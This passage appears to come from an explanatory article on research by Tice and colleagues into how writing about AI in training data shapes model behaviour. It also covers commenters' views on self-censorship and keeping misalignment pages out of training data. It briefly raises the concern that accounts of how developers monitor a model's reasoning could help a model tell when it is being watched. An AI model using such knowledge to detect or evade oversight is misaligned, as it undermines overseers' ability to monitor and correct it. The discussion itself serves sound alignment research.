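Tice and colleagues advise developers to add examples of AI behaving well, which worked much better than removing discussion of AI. They don't recommend that people talk less about the danger. Many of their good examples describe a system that considers a harmful action, explains why it would be wrong and chooses the alternative, and writing such an example requires describing the danger. But they think companies may need to filter some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because it could help a model detect when people are watching.

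One commenter on Turner's post doubted that writers could make a difference by censoring themselves when training data contains trillions of other tokens. Another suggested that websites discussing misalignment should try to stop AI companies from collecting their pages. Companies can also leave those pages out of their training data, and people would still be able to read them.
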